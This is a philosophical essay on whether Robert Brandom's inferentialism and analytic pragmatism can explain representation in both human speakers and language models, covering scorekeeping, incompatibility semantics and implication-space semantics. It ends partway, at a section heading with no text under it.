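# Can one inferential and pragmatic account explain representation in both humans and machines?

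## The question and the ideas it rests on

A parrot, a child and a language model can each produce the sentence "the tomato is red". The parrot has learned to squawk it when someone holds up a tomato. The child says it at the table and, if asked, will add that the tomato is therefore coloured and can't be green all over. The language model, a computer program trained to predict text, prints the sentence in answer to a typed question and, if asked, adds much the same things as the child. Which of the three represents a tomato as red?

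The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that speakers represent the world by taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. On this account, a form of inferentialism, the child differs from the parrot because the child knows some of what follows from the claim and some of what it rules out. Brandom developed the account for human speakers. In 2013 the philosopher Raffaela Giovagnoli proposed that a later version of it, his "analytic pragmatism", could supply a notion of representation common to human and artificial agents. Language models have since made that proposal hard to ignore because they produce such inferences, but philosophers disagree about whether producing them is enough for representation.

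### Representation and aboutness

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for other things or are about them, often things outside the system. A representation's content is what it represents. Its vehicle is whatever physically carries that content, such as activity in a group of neurons or a pattern of numbers in a computer. One can study a vehicle without deciding what content it carries, or whether it carries any. A whole thought has what philosophers call propositional content, which means it represents something as being so, for example that the tomato is red. The concept *red* supplies only part of that content, the property of being red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* uses a broader definition, on which a representation is any object with semantic properties such as reference or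 truth conditions. This definition also covers spoken and printed sentences, whose vehicles are sounds and ink.

Intentionality is the general name for this property of being about something. It has no special connection with intending to do things. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. They also note that aboutness is an odd relation, unlike sitting next to someone. Nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist, yet people have had beliefs about Poseidon. Aboutness also depends on how the believer picks the object out. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is.

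A printed encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but its intentionality is derived, because it is about them only because people wrote it and use it to inform one another. A thing has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone having to interpret or use it. Many philosophers think that human beliefs have original intentionality and are the source of whatever meaning books and maps have. Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were talking to somebody, but on the usual view the machine would still be a tool, and its answers would be about the world only through the purposes of the people who consult it. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but add that "it is not really an argument".

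Their best-known example is a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine goes into a certain physical state, call it Q. Sometimes a metal slug also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake. Now suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, where it is used to accept quarter-balboas. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as the American quarter, so the machine can't distinguish between the two. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but accepting an American quarter is now the mistake. What Q represents changed when the users' purposes changed, as one would expect if Q had always got its meaning from the users.

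### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

What state Q represents determines which occurrences of Q are errors. This is true of much more than drinks machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that many philosophers think a state must be capable of misrepresenting to genuinely represent. For example, a belief that today is sunny is true if the day is sunny and false if it isn't. If a state counted as correct in any weather, its owner could learn nothing about the weather from it, and there would be no reason to call it a belief about sunshine.

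Simple theories fail this requirement, even though it sounds easy to meet. Suppose a state represents cats if and only if cats, and only cats, cause it. A small fox then causes Joan to go into the state that cats usually cause. We want to say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. But on this theory, since a fox has now caused the state, it must have meant "a cat or a small fox" from the start, and Joan was right. The same reasoning turns every apparent error into a correct representation of something broader. Likewise, if the parrot also squawks "the tomato is red" at a red rubber ball, its squawk means "tomato or ball" on this theory, and the parrot is never wrong.

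Replacing causes with statistical information does not help. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual scene. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system has misrepresented where the object is. But the wearer's inner states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's and carry as much information about it, so a measure of information would not show any error. Baker and colleagues point out that computer scientists often use "representation" in this sense, in which any inner state that varies with the input represents the input. That usage is fine for engineering, but when a researcher reports that a network "represents" colour, one has to ask whether the network could get a colour wrong.

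So a theory of representation needs a standard that a state can fail to meet, and theorists disagree about where that standard comes from. In the drinks machine it comes from the users, so the machine has only derived intentionality. Another candidate is biological function. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what natural selection kept such glands for. Teleological theories treat Joan's fox-induced state as a roughly similar malfunction. Defenders of these theories take such norms to be descriptive, so nothing follows from them about what anybody ought to do. Brandom instead bases the standard on the way speakers hold one another to what they have said, and on his account it does have consequences for what they ought to do.

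A representation most often fails by being false, but it can fail in other ways. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts an order that nobody should obey as an inapt representation, even though an order can't be false.

### Reference first, or inference first

Anyone who understands "the tomato is red" can infer that the tomato is coloured. Philosophers explain this connection in two opposite directions. The more familiar explanation starts with reference. The word "red" picks out a property, and the sentence is true if the tomato has that property. The inference is good because whatever is red is coloured, so it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. This account explains good inference in terms of meaning, understood as truth conditions. *Elenchus* (2026), a paper on building knowledge bases through dialogue, describes inferentialism as reversing this order. For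 an inferentialist, the sentence gets its meaning from what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. Inferentialists introduce talk of truth and reference later, to spell out relations that speakers already respect in practice.

The inversion depends on there being good inferences that do not rely on logical form, such as the step from "it is red" to "it is coloured". This step follows by no rule of formal logic, yet a speaker who rejected it would show a poor grasp of "red", however well they understood logic. Inferentialists call such steps material inferences and treat them as basic. Words like "if" and "not" then let speakers state them explicitly, as when someone says that if a thing is red, it is coloured.

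One reason to prefer this order is that responding to red things seems too little for having the concept of red. A device can respond reliably to red light, as a thermostat responds to cold, without understanding anything. It appears to lack any sense that red things are coloured and not blue. Another reason, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* traces to Gottlob Frege, is that reference alone doesn't capture every difference in meaning. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet a person can reasonably accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. The expressions differ in the inferences that person is ready to make with them.

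Inferentialists need to explain how reference comes out of inference. This is easy for some words. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* describes a sort of account on which a mental symbol stands for "and" if accepting P and accepting Q leads a thinker to accept the combination, and accepting the combination leads the thinker to accept each part. It is hard to see what more "and" could require. "Red" is harder, because inferences from words to other words seem never to connect "red" to red things. Many inferentialists therefore include some moves that link language to perception and action, such as seeing a tomato and saying "red", or hearing "pass me the red one" and reaching for it. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who gave the first systematic theory of this type, called them language-entry and language-departure moves. Theories that include them are called "long-armed", and theories that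 include only relations between sentences are called "short-armed". The choice between them matters a good deal when the theory is applied to a system that has learned from text alone.

### Two kinds of inferential role

An obvious worry about explaining meaning by inference is that inference already involves meaning, since we infer one claim from another and claims have content. Theorists answer this worry by explaining inferential roles in other terms, but they disagree about which terms to use.

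Gilbert Harman and Ned Block take the naturalistic route and treat the role as a causal pattern. A thought has its content because of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, includes the effects a thought would have had if the stimuli or the thinker's other states had been different, so the pattern covers possible transitions as well as actual ones. The common description of such roles as "in the head" is roughly right for some versions, but Harman argues, in a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, that nobody should conceive of conceptual role as completely internal.

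Brandom, following Sellars, holds that norms fix the meaning of a sentence by settling which inferences a speaker ought to draw, may draw, or may not draw, regardless of which ones the speaker actually tends to draw.

If meaning is simply the pattern of transitions a person makes, then a man who always passes from "it's a whale" to "it's a fish" is partly fixing what he means by "whale", and it is difficult to say what he has got wrong. On Brandom's view, "whale" is a public word, and by calling the animal a whale the man has committed himself to its being a mammal, whether or not that ever occurs to him. The causal version has the same trouble here as with Joan's fox, because a thing can fail to perform its function but can't fall short of its dispositions in the same way. Naturalists can reply by appealing to normal or characteristic roles, or by adding a function that learning or evolution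 has selected. Normativists, for their part, must explain where the "ought" at the bottom of their theory comes from. Their usual answer is that people institute such norms through their behaviour towards one another, but this needs a good deal of working out.

Much of the dispute about machines depends on whether an inferential role is a causal pattern or a matter of what one ought to infer. If it is a causal pattern, then whether a language model has the concept *red* is largely an empirical question, settled by looking at which transitions the model makes and would make. If it is normative, even a flawless record of transitions would not settle the question, because we would also need to know whether the model can be obliged to give reasons.

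Brandom distinguishes sentience from sapience. Sentience is the awareness that people share with many animals that have no language, and sapience is the capacity for concepts and reasons. Brandom (2018) holds that content "in the sense that matters for sapience" comes from a role in reasoning. Declarative sentences are the main carriers of this content, because what they express can serve as a reason and can itself need one. The parrot is sentient but, by this standard, not sapient, while the child is both or is on the way to being both. Unlike parrots, language models raise the possibility that something could handle reasons without being sentient.

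### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units with a number, called a weight, on each connection. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its prediction error, and repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further, first on sample conversations and then on answers that people have ranked. This shifts the weights towards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. The weights persist after training, whereas activations are temporary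 values that the units compute for each input. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again.

The objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does, and later training optimises the network for things besides prediction. So we can't conclude that such a system only predicts tokens, or that this settles the question about tomatoes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls that inference the redescription fallacy. People who rank a model's answers are giving it a kind of feedback, but it doesn't follow that they are holding it to a norm in the way that a parent holds a child to what the child has said.

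### Four views

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) counts sixteen logically possible positions on whether language models have meaning. The positions differ on which systems have meaning, whether that meaning is inferential or referential, and what gives the systems reference. Only five have had defenders. Four broader views matter most to whether Brandom's account can cover both people and machines.

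Some philosophers and scientists hold that models meet the inferential standard, since text is full of evidence about how concepts bear on one another, and a network that learns those relations has learned what gives the concepts their meaning. Others accept that models reproduce these patterns but deny that models are answerable for what they output. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" without making a commitment it could be called on to defend. A third view is that a machine's symbols mean something only to the people who read them. John Searle defended this view with his Chinese room thought experiment, and *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* has defended it more recently. A fourth view is that if a model represents anything, its content lies in internal states that carry information about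 the world and steer what the model does, rather than in the sentences it produces.

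## How Brandom explains representation in human speakers

Philosophers of language have tended either to build theories of what sentences mean or to study what people do with them. Brandom thinks neither project can succeed without the other. His main book, *Making It Explicit* (1994), starts with what people do when they make a claim and only much later turns to what the claim is about. The core of the book is a small set of rules for keeping track of what people have said.

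### What a speaker does in making a claim

When the child at the table says that the tomato is red, she licenses everyone who hears her to repeat the claim and use it in their own reasoning, and she takes on the responsibility of defending it if challenged. Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, a summary of the book, argues that this combination of authority and responsibility makes a remark an assertion. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment but may lack entitlement, Brandom's term for the standing to make the claim. For example, someone who guesses the winner of a race and announces it as a fact is committed but not entitled.

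On Brandom's account, a competent speaker is entitled to a claim by default until somebody challenges it. If speakers had to establish their entitlement first, every reason would need a further reason and nobody could begin. A challenger normally asserts something incompatible with the claim, and must be at least as entitled to that assertion as the speaker was to the original claim. The speaker can then give reasons or refer the challenger to the person they heard the claim from. If the speaker can do neither, the only penalty is that the assertion loses its authority, so listeners may no longer rely on it.

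Brandom compares commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion. The comparison does have limits, because we normally assume that obligation implies permission, yet a speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. If Laurier's doubt about commitment is sound, it is also harder to say what is missing from a system that tracks commitments perfectly but isn't bound by any of them.

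### Three relations between claims

Brandom uses commitments and entitlements to describe inference without assuming that the sentences already mean something. Suppose you believe that all the yachts in the harbour are sloops. If a friend tells you that the *John B.* is a yacht in the harbour, you will take her to be committed to its being a sloop, whether or not she realises it. Brandom calls such an inference commitment-preserving. Commitment-preserving inference generalises deductive inference to cases that don't depend on logical form.

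Other inferences pass on only entitlement. Sailors say that a red sky at night is a sign of good weather. Someone who accepts this and sees a red sunset has a reason to say that tomorrow will be fine, but they are not committed to saying so, because they may also have noticed that the barometer is falling. These entitlement-preserving inferences generalise inductive reasoning.

Finally, two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. I can tell my boss that I will be in the office all day tomorrow and tell you that I will drive you to the airport in the afternoon. I would then have undertaken both commitments, but I can't be entitled to either while I have both.

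Incompatibility also yields an inferential relation, entailment. Everything incompatible with being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, is also incompatible with being a mammal, so being a mammal entails being a vertebrate. The entailment doesn't hold in the other direction, because no reptile is a mammal, yet every reptile is a vertebrate.

Brandom argues that an entailment of this type always preserves commitment. Suppose a speaker claims that an animal is a mammal. The speaker must then defend the claim against any proper challenge, which is an assertion of something incompatible with it. Whatever is incompatible with "it is a vertebrate" is also incompatible with "it is a mammal", so a speaker who must defend the second claim against every challenge must also defend the first. By a similar argument, the speaker has licensed others to assert that the animal is a vertebrate. Commitment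 to a claim consists only of taking on its defence and licensing others to assert it, so the speaker is committed to "it is a vertebrate". Brandom reasons similarly that whatever preserves commitment also preserves entitlement, at least by default.

These implications hold in only one direction. The sailors' rule preserves entitlement but not commitment. The harbour inference preserves commitment, but only because of which boats happen to be there. If a ketch had sailed in, it would have been a yacht in the harbour but not a sloop. By contrast, Brandom's octopus would have been a vertebrate if it had been a mammal.

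The argument depends heavily on what counts as a challenge. If merely asking "how do you know it's a vertebrate?" counted as one, a speaker might face challenges to "vertebrate" that were not challenges to "mammal", and the argument would fail.

### Keeping score

A conversation changes what the people in it are committed and entitled to. To understand a remark, on Brandom's account, is to know what difference it makes to these statuses, and he calls keeping track of them scorekeeping. When Ann asserts something, each listener updates Ann's entry in three steps:

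1. Add a commitment to the claim, and to everything that the listener thinks follows from it by commitment-preserving inference.
2. Add an entitlement to everything that the listener thinks follows from it by entitlement-preserving inference.
3. Remove Ann's entitlement to any claim that is incompatible with something she is committed to.

The content of a sentence is roughly a rule that gives, for each possible state of the score, the state that would follow if somebody asserted the sentence. Listeners show they are keeping score by objecting, relying on what people tell them, and asking for reasons. They do not need to write anything down or think about "entitlement". Because each listener applies the inferences he or she takes to be good, each participant has a separate scorecard, and there is no official one.

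Brandom thinks this gives his account an advantage over theories on which a belief's content is its causal role. Causal theories, he argues, have trouble with people who believe incompatible things, since a person can't be in two states that cause incompatible behaviour at the same time. On his account, holding incompatible commitments is no more mysterious than making promises one can't keep. He considers the obvious reply, that such people keep their beliefs in separate compartments, and calls it ad hoc. That seems a little hasty, since people often do keep inconsistent beliefs apart, and a causal theorist could reasonably treat this as a discovery about people. But Brandom's account also explains why the person has a problem that needs fixing.

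If scorekeeping covered only inferences between sentences, it would not connect the word "red" with red things. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) calls the view that such inferences are enough "hyperinferentialism", and thinks it plausible for logical words and perhaps some of mathematics. For "red", he also counts the circumstances in which people properly apply the word and the consequences of applying it, even where these are not sentences. He imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun whatever is associated with death. When they see something white, they apply their word to it and keep away. By using the word, they endorse the step from seeing the thing to avoiding it, which Brandom counts as inferential in a broad sense. His theory is therefore long-armed, meaning that it includes moves from perception into language and from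 language into action.

A scorekeeper takes perception into account by treating someone as a reliable reporter. If Ben considers Ann reliable about red things, her saying "that's red" gives him a reason to say so himself. He infers his own entitlement to the claim from the commitment he attributes to her. If he knows that she is looking at the tomato under orange light, he can disagree with her this time and still consider her reliable. Nobody treats the parrot as a speaker in this way, even though its squawk may be just as well correlated with red things. One could use it as an instrument, like a thermometer, but it would be odd to ask it to defend its squawk.

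The three relations between claims, together with perception, action and testimony, make six structures. Brandom contends that any practice with all six is a practice of giving and asking for reasons, and that its sentences have conceptual content. He writes that communities of extraterrestrials or digital computers would need the same structure to qualify as people we could talk to. Because he refers to communities, it isn't obvious how a single machine that talks only with humans fits the description.

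### From inference to reference

Brandom has to explain what somebody was talking about in terms of what they said, and he does it in stages.

A name can't be a premise or a conclusion, so it has no inferential role by itself, but it affects which inferences the sentences containing it can enter into. Following Frege, Brandom says that two expressions have the same role if substituting one for the other never turns a good inference into a bad one. He also uses substitution to explain singular terms, which are expressions, such as names or "the tomato", that purport to pick out one object. From "Benjamin Franklin walked" one can infer "the inventor of bifocals walked", and vice versa. If we replace the predicate instead, the inference may work in only one direction. "Franklin walked" implies "Franklin moved", but he could have moved without walking. Substitutions of singular terms are always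 reversible, so the terms fall into groups whose members can stand in for one another. Someone who puts "Franklin" and "the inventor of bifocals" in one group is, in practice, treating them as referring to the same man.

Substitution requires expressions that speakers can repeat, and this causes trouble for words like "that". If I point at a tomato and say "that is ripe", I can't rely on the same word to pick out the same tomato a minute later, when I may be pointing at something else. Pronouns solve this problem by taking their reference from an earlier expression, as "it" does from "that" in "That is ripe, so it will taste good". Linguists call this relation anaphora. Brandom (2018), in *Week 9 Notes*, explains it as inheritance. The pronoun inherits the whole group of terms that could replace the earlier expression. Speakers can therefore keep referring to the tomato through a long stretch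 of reasoning without pointing again. This also works between speakers, so you can say "it isn't ripe" and disagree with me about the same tomato.

The last stage explains what we are doing when we say what somebody's belief is about. *Week 9 Handout* (Brandom, 2018) illustrates an ambiguity with the sentence "The President of the United States will be a woman by 2021." This can mean that whoever holds the office in 2021 will be a woman, which philosophers call the de dicto reading. On the de re reading, the sentence is about the person who is president at the time of speaking, Donald Trump, and means that he will be a woman by 2021.

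Reports of belief have the same two readings. To work out what follows from another person's claim, we need to combine it with other premises. Brandom (2018) explains in *Week 10 Handout* that these can be premises the other person accepts or premises we accept. "Ann believes that…" introduces words she would stand by, while "Ann believes of…" lets the person reporting her belief describe the object in a way she might reject.

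### A conversation with two scorecards

Suppose Ann and Ben are in a kitchen with a single orange mushroom in a basket. Ann says, "The mushroom in the basket is a chanterelle." Her friend Dora, who collects mushrooms, told her so. Ann and Ben both know that chanterelles are safe to eat once cooked. But Ben picked this mushroom from a rotting stump and saw sharp gills under the cap. Chanterelles have blunt ridges instead, so he thinks it is a jack-o'-lantern, which is poisonous.

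When Ann speaks, she and Ben each record two commitments for her, that the mushroom is a chanterelle and that it is safe to eat. She has entitlement by default, and she inherited it from Dora. On Ann's scorecard, Ben may now repeat her claim, but on his own he may not, because he is already committed to something incompatible with it.

Ben answers, "It has gills. It's a jack-o'-lantern." His "it" inherits its reference from Ann's phrase "the mushroom in the basket", so the two of them are disagreeing about one mushroom, despite describing it differently. His reply is also a proper challenge, since it is an incompatible claim for which he has good evidence. Ann refers him to Dora. At this point the scorecards look like this:

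| | Ann's scorecard | Ben's scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is committed to | It is a chanterelle and safe to eat | It is a chanterelle and safe to eat, and so the mushroom from the stump is safe to eat |
| Ann's entitlement | Good, because Dora knows mushrooms | Good until he challenged it |
| Ben is committed to | It has gills, is a jack-o'-lantern and is poisonous | The same, and it came from the stump |
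| Ben's entitlement | Doubtful, because Dora disagrees | Good, because he saw the gills |
| The scorekeeper's own view | Safe to eat | Poisonous |

The first row has an extra entry because Ben treats "the mushroom in the basket" and "the mushroom from the stump" as interchangeable. Ann doesn't know about the stump, but in Ben's view she has still committed herself to a claim about that mushroom.

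Now Ben telephones a neighbour. He could say, "Ann believes that the mushroom in the basket is safe to eat," or, "Ann believes of a poisonous mushroom that it is safe to eat." Ann would accept the first report and reject the second, since she doesn't think that any poisonous mushroom is safe. Yet both sentences attribute the same commitment to her. In the second, Ben uses his own premises to say which thing she is talking about, so the neighbour would know to hurry over.

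In Brandom's explanation of reference, when Ben says what Ann's belief is of, he identifies the thing he thinks he would have to examine to find out whether she is right. To do this, he has to keep her commitments separate from his own and be able to move between them. This ability also allows people with very different theories to talk about the same thing. In Brandom's example, a Zoroastrian who worships the sun as divine means something different by "the Sun" than an astronomer does, but each can report what the other believes of it.

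Brandom writes that "there is no inference without reference", and he holds that anything that can serve as a premise already represents something. Readers sometimes take him to mean that inference comes first and speakers add reference later, but he puts inference first only in the order of explanation. He claims that one can say, in terms of inference alone, what speakers must do for their words to have both inferential and referential content. If he is right, any system that makes real inferences already has some reference.

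### Error and objectivity

This account allows for error because every scorekeeper distinguishes what others are committed to from what is true. In an essay on assertion, Brandom points out that we can ask separately whether a speaker was entitled to make an assertion and whether it is true. Ann was entitled to call the mushroom a chanterelle because Dora usually knows, but if Ben is right, Ann's assertion was false.

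Suppose Ann now turns the mushroom over and sees the gills. What she sees commits her to its having gills, and what she said earlier commits her to its being a chanterelle. The meanings of her words make these commitments incompatible, so she is entitled to neither until she gives one up, but they do not determine which one she should give up. Brandom describes a microbiologist in the same position, who concludes from a patient's symptoms that some bacteria are *E. coli*, which should not hold a violet stain, and then watches them turn purple. She has to revise something, but it could be the diagnosis, the record of the patient's exposure to infection, or her confidence that she applied the stain correctly.

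Ann and Ben might both be wrong, since the mushroom could be a third species. A theory that explains meaning by what speakers may assert risks losing this possibility, because it can seem to reduce truth to whatever the group allows its members to say. Brandom guards against this by appealing to incompatibility between claims. A speaker in a position to assert "the mushroom is poisonous" is more or less always in a position to assert "I am entitled to claim that the mushroom is poisonous", and vice versa. But "there have never been any speakers" is incompatible with the second claim and not with the first, so the two claims have different contents, and only the second is about speakers.

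One might object that each scorecard belongs to somebody. When Ben says that Ann is wrong, he compares her commitments with his own; he cannot compare them with the mushroom itself. Brandom accepts this. For him, objectivity is a feature that every perspective shares, since everyone has to distinguish what is so from what people take to be so, and no single perspective has final authority. This explains very well how people can *treat* their claims as answerable to the world, but it is less clear that it explains how the claims really are answerable to it. Perception helps explain this, since Ann did not choose to see gills, but that explanation depends heavily on what makes her a reliable observer.

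### Incompatibility as a formal theory

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom built a formal theory of meaning on incompatibility alone. It does not begin by assigning objects to names or truth values to sentences. It begins with a list of which claims exclude which. Write I(p) for the set of claims incompatible with p. Then

p entails q if and only if I(q) is contained in I(p).

A tiny language might contain only the claims that a certain animal is a donkey, a mammal, a fish, a reptile or a horse. "Donkey" excludes "fish", "reptile" and "horse", while "mammal" excludes only "fish" and "reptile". "Donkey" excludes everything that "mammal" excludes, so "donkey" entails "mammal". "Mammal" doesn't entail "donkey", because "donkey" also excludes "horse", and "donkey" is the more informative claim because it excludes more.

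The results depend on what else can be said in the language. If we delete "horse" from the language, then "donkey" and "mammal" exclude exactly the same claims, and each entails the other. So the content of "donkey" depends on the other words in the language. Philosophers call this feature holism, and it has drawn a great deal of criticism.

The full theory applies incompatibility to sets of claims, because three claims can be incompatible when no two of them are. The logical words then have simple definitions. A set is incompatible with "p and q" if it is incompatible with p and q taken together. "Not p" is the weakest claim incompatible with p, meaning that everything incompatible with p entails "not p". In the tiny language, "it is not a donkey" follows from "it is a fish", from "it is a reptile" and from "it is a horse".

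But the theory also assumes that incompatible claims remain incompatible whatever one adds to them, an assumption Brandom later dropped. It follows that no added premise can spoil an entailment. If some premises entail q, then whatever is incompatible with q is incompatible with those premises. By the assumption, it is also incompatible with any larger set that includes them, so the larger set entails q too. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It suits mathematics well, but most everyday reasoning doesn't have it.

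### How a good inference goes bad

If somebody strikes a dry match, it will light. That is a perfectly good inference, and anyone who has used matches makes it. Now suppose, as Brandom does, that a strong enough magnetic field would stop the match from lighting, and that a shielding cage around it would keep out the field. A match can't burn without oxygen, with or without a cage. These three extra premises can occur in eight combinations:

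| Strong magnetic field | Shielding cage | No oxygen | Does it follow that the match lights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | Yes |
| – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Yes | – | – | No |
| Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| – | – | Yes | No |
| – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The inference holds in three of the eight cases. Adding the field makes it fail, and then adding the cage makes it hold again, so we can't describe the problem with just a list of premises that each make the inference fail for good.

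A traditional logician might say that the inference was incomplete and that its real premises include "there is oxygen", "there is no unshielded magnetic field" and so on, but this list is hard to finish. Somebody might drop the match in a bucket or coat it in glue, and a person can understand "match" without having thought of every such possibility. One can add "other things being equal", but Brandom regards that phrase as a way of admitting that the inference is defeasible, not of supplying the missing premises.

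Incompatibility semantics can't count the step from striking a match to its lighting as an entailment, because "There is no oxygen" is incompatible with the match's lighting but compatible with somebody's striking it. The older account in *Making It Explicit* handles this step better because it treats entitlement as provisional. But Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that it can't restore entitlement in cases like the following. We conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. If we then learn that Tweety has a jetpack, we ought to be able to say again that Tweety can fly. However, the third step of Brandom's scorekeeping rule removes entitlement to any claim incompatible with a commitment that the speaker has. The speaker is still committed to Tweety's being a penguin, so if "penguin" excludes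 "can fly", learning about the jetpack doesn't restore the entitlement. The match in its cage raises the same difficulty.

### Content as a range of robustness

A repair has to let incompatibilities appear and disappear as people add premises. Brandom's followers had been working on such a repair for some time. In *Exploring incompatibility*, Turbanti (2017) discusses versions of incompatibility semantics that use ranges of counterfactual robustness to give up monotonicity. The fullest treatment is *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), by Brandom and the philosopher Ulf Hlobil. Its formal theory is called implication-space semantics. According to Brandom's *Lecture 3*, Daniel Kaplan first adapted the theory from work by the logician Jean-Yves Girard, and Hlobil developed it further for the book.

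The theory considers every pair made up of a set of premises and a set of conclusions from a language's sentences. Some of these pairs are good implications. Roughly, a pair is good if it would be out of bounds to accept all its premises and reject all its conclusions. The theory records an incompatibility as a good implication with an empty set of conclusions, since accepting the premises together is then already out of bounds. A good pair may stop being good when more sentences are added to it. For example, "Tweety is a penguin" and "Tweety can fly" can be incompatible by themselves but compatible once we add "Tweety has a jetpack."

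Dropping monotonicity has another welcome effect. If adding conclusions could never spoil an implication, any incompatible set of premises would imply every sentence. Without monotonicity, a person who calls the same animal a donkey and a horse has still made a mistake, but it doesn't follow that their claims imply every unrelated sentence.

*Handout for Lecture 3 Roles and Reasons* distinguishes whether an implication is good from its range of subjunctive (or counterfactual) robustness, which is the set of additions to its premises and conclusions that give a good implication. For the match, if we consider only the three extra premises, the range has three members: no addition, the cage alone, and the field together with the cage. The inference from somebody's striking the match to the match's having moved is also good without additions, but it is good with all eight combinations of the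 extra premises. The two inferences therefore have different ranges, and somebody who couldn't tell them apart would not know much about matches.

Sentences get their content from such ranges. Hlobil and Brandom give each sentence two roles, one as a premise and one as a conclusion. Each role consists of all the additions that make a good implication when the sentence is in that position. The content of "the match lights" is this pair of roles, so it includes what would follow from the match's lighting, what would be a reason to expect it, and all the circumstances in which those reasons would stop being reasons.

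This is very demanding. Three extra premises gave eight cases, and each new one doubles the number, so twenty would give more than a million. No speaker has gone through them all. Hlobil and Brandom are describing a sentence's content, and a speaker can use the sentence while only partly grasping that content, just as Ann can call something a chanterelle without knowing about gills. But this makes a few correct inferences weak evidence that somebody understands a word, and we would also want to know how they respond when the circumstances change.

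### What "if" and "not" are for

Horty (2026), in a review of *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, describes Brandom's approach as a combination of inferentialism and expressivism. Expressivism here is the view that logical words let people state the inferences they already make. Brandom holds that people could reason perfectly well without such words. They could infer "it's coloured" from "it's red" and object when somebody called a thing both red and green all over. But they couldn't say that these inferences were good or bad until they had words like "if", which let them say "if it's red, it's coloured". On the usual view, by contrast, logic comes first, and everyday reasoning is good to the extent that we can fit it into logical form.

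Once speakers can state an inference, they can argue about it. One of Brandom's examples is "Boche", a wartime slur for Germans. Anyone who used it was inferring from a man's being German that he was cruel, without having to state the connection. "If he is German, he is cruel" states that connection as a claim, so a listener can ask for the evidence.

In implication-space semantics, "if A then B" follows from some premises exactly when B follows from those premises together with A. For example, "if she strikes the match, it will light" follows from "the match is dry", but not once we add that there is no oxygen. "Not" swaps a sentence's roles as premise and conclusion, so "it is not red" works as a premise where "it is red" works as a conclusion, and vice versa. These definitions leave the inferences between non-logical sentences unchanged, as they must if speakers are to use logical words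 to describe their practice without changing it.

The conditional is not a premise that the original inference was missing. Lewis Carroll showed why in a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts some premises but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows from them. It then asks for another premise, that the conclusion follows from the longer list, and it can keep asking forever. At some point one has to make the inference without adding another premise. Brandom treats wants in the same way. "I want to stay dry" expresses my readiness to go from "only an umbrella will keep me dry" to taking an umbrella.

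Words like "every" and "some" have been harder to fit into the theory. The usual rules allow "everyone" to replace a single name in a premise because the general claim contains at least as much information. But added information can undermine a defeasible inference. For example, the fact that Ann is coming to the party may be a good reason to think she will enjoy it, but the fact that everyone in the city is coming is not. *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics* (2026) extends the theory to these words and allows for counterexamples to the usual rules, while keeping every classically valid inference.

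Brandom treats "of" and "about", like "if", as words that let speakers state what they could already act on. Ben could distinguish Ann's view of the mushroom from his own before he could report the difference, for instance by keeping her away from the frying pan. The sentence "She believes of a poisonous mushroom that it is safe" lets him state that difference. A community without these words could still have beliefs about mushrooms, provided its members already held one another to what they said and corrected one another when it turned out to be false.

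## Brandom's test for whether a machine could mean anything

Brandom's account of scorekeeping doesn't obviously require a human body or brain, so perhaps a machine could keep score and make claims of its own. Brandom took up this possibility in the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing*, which is based on his John Locke Lectures at Oxford. In his method there, analytic pragmatism, he analyses meanings by asking what one must do in order to say something. When he applies this method to machines, he asks whether anyone could build the ability to talk out of simpler abilities, rather than whether a computer can think.

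### Practices and vocabularies

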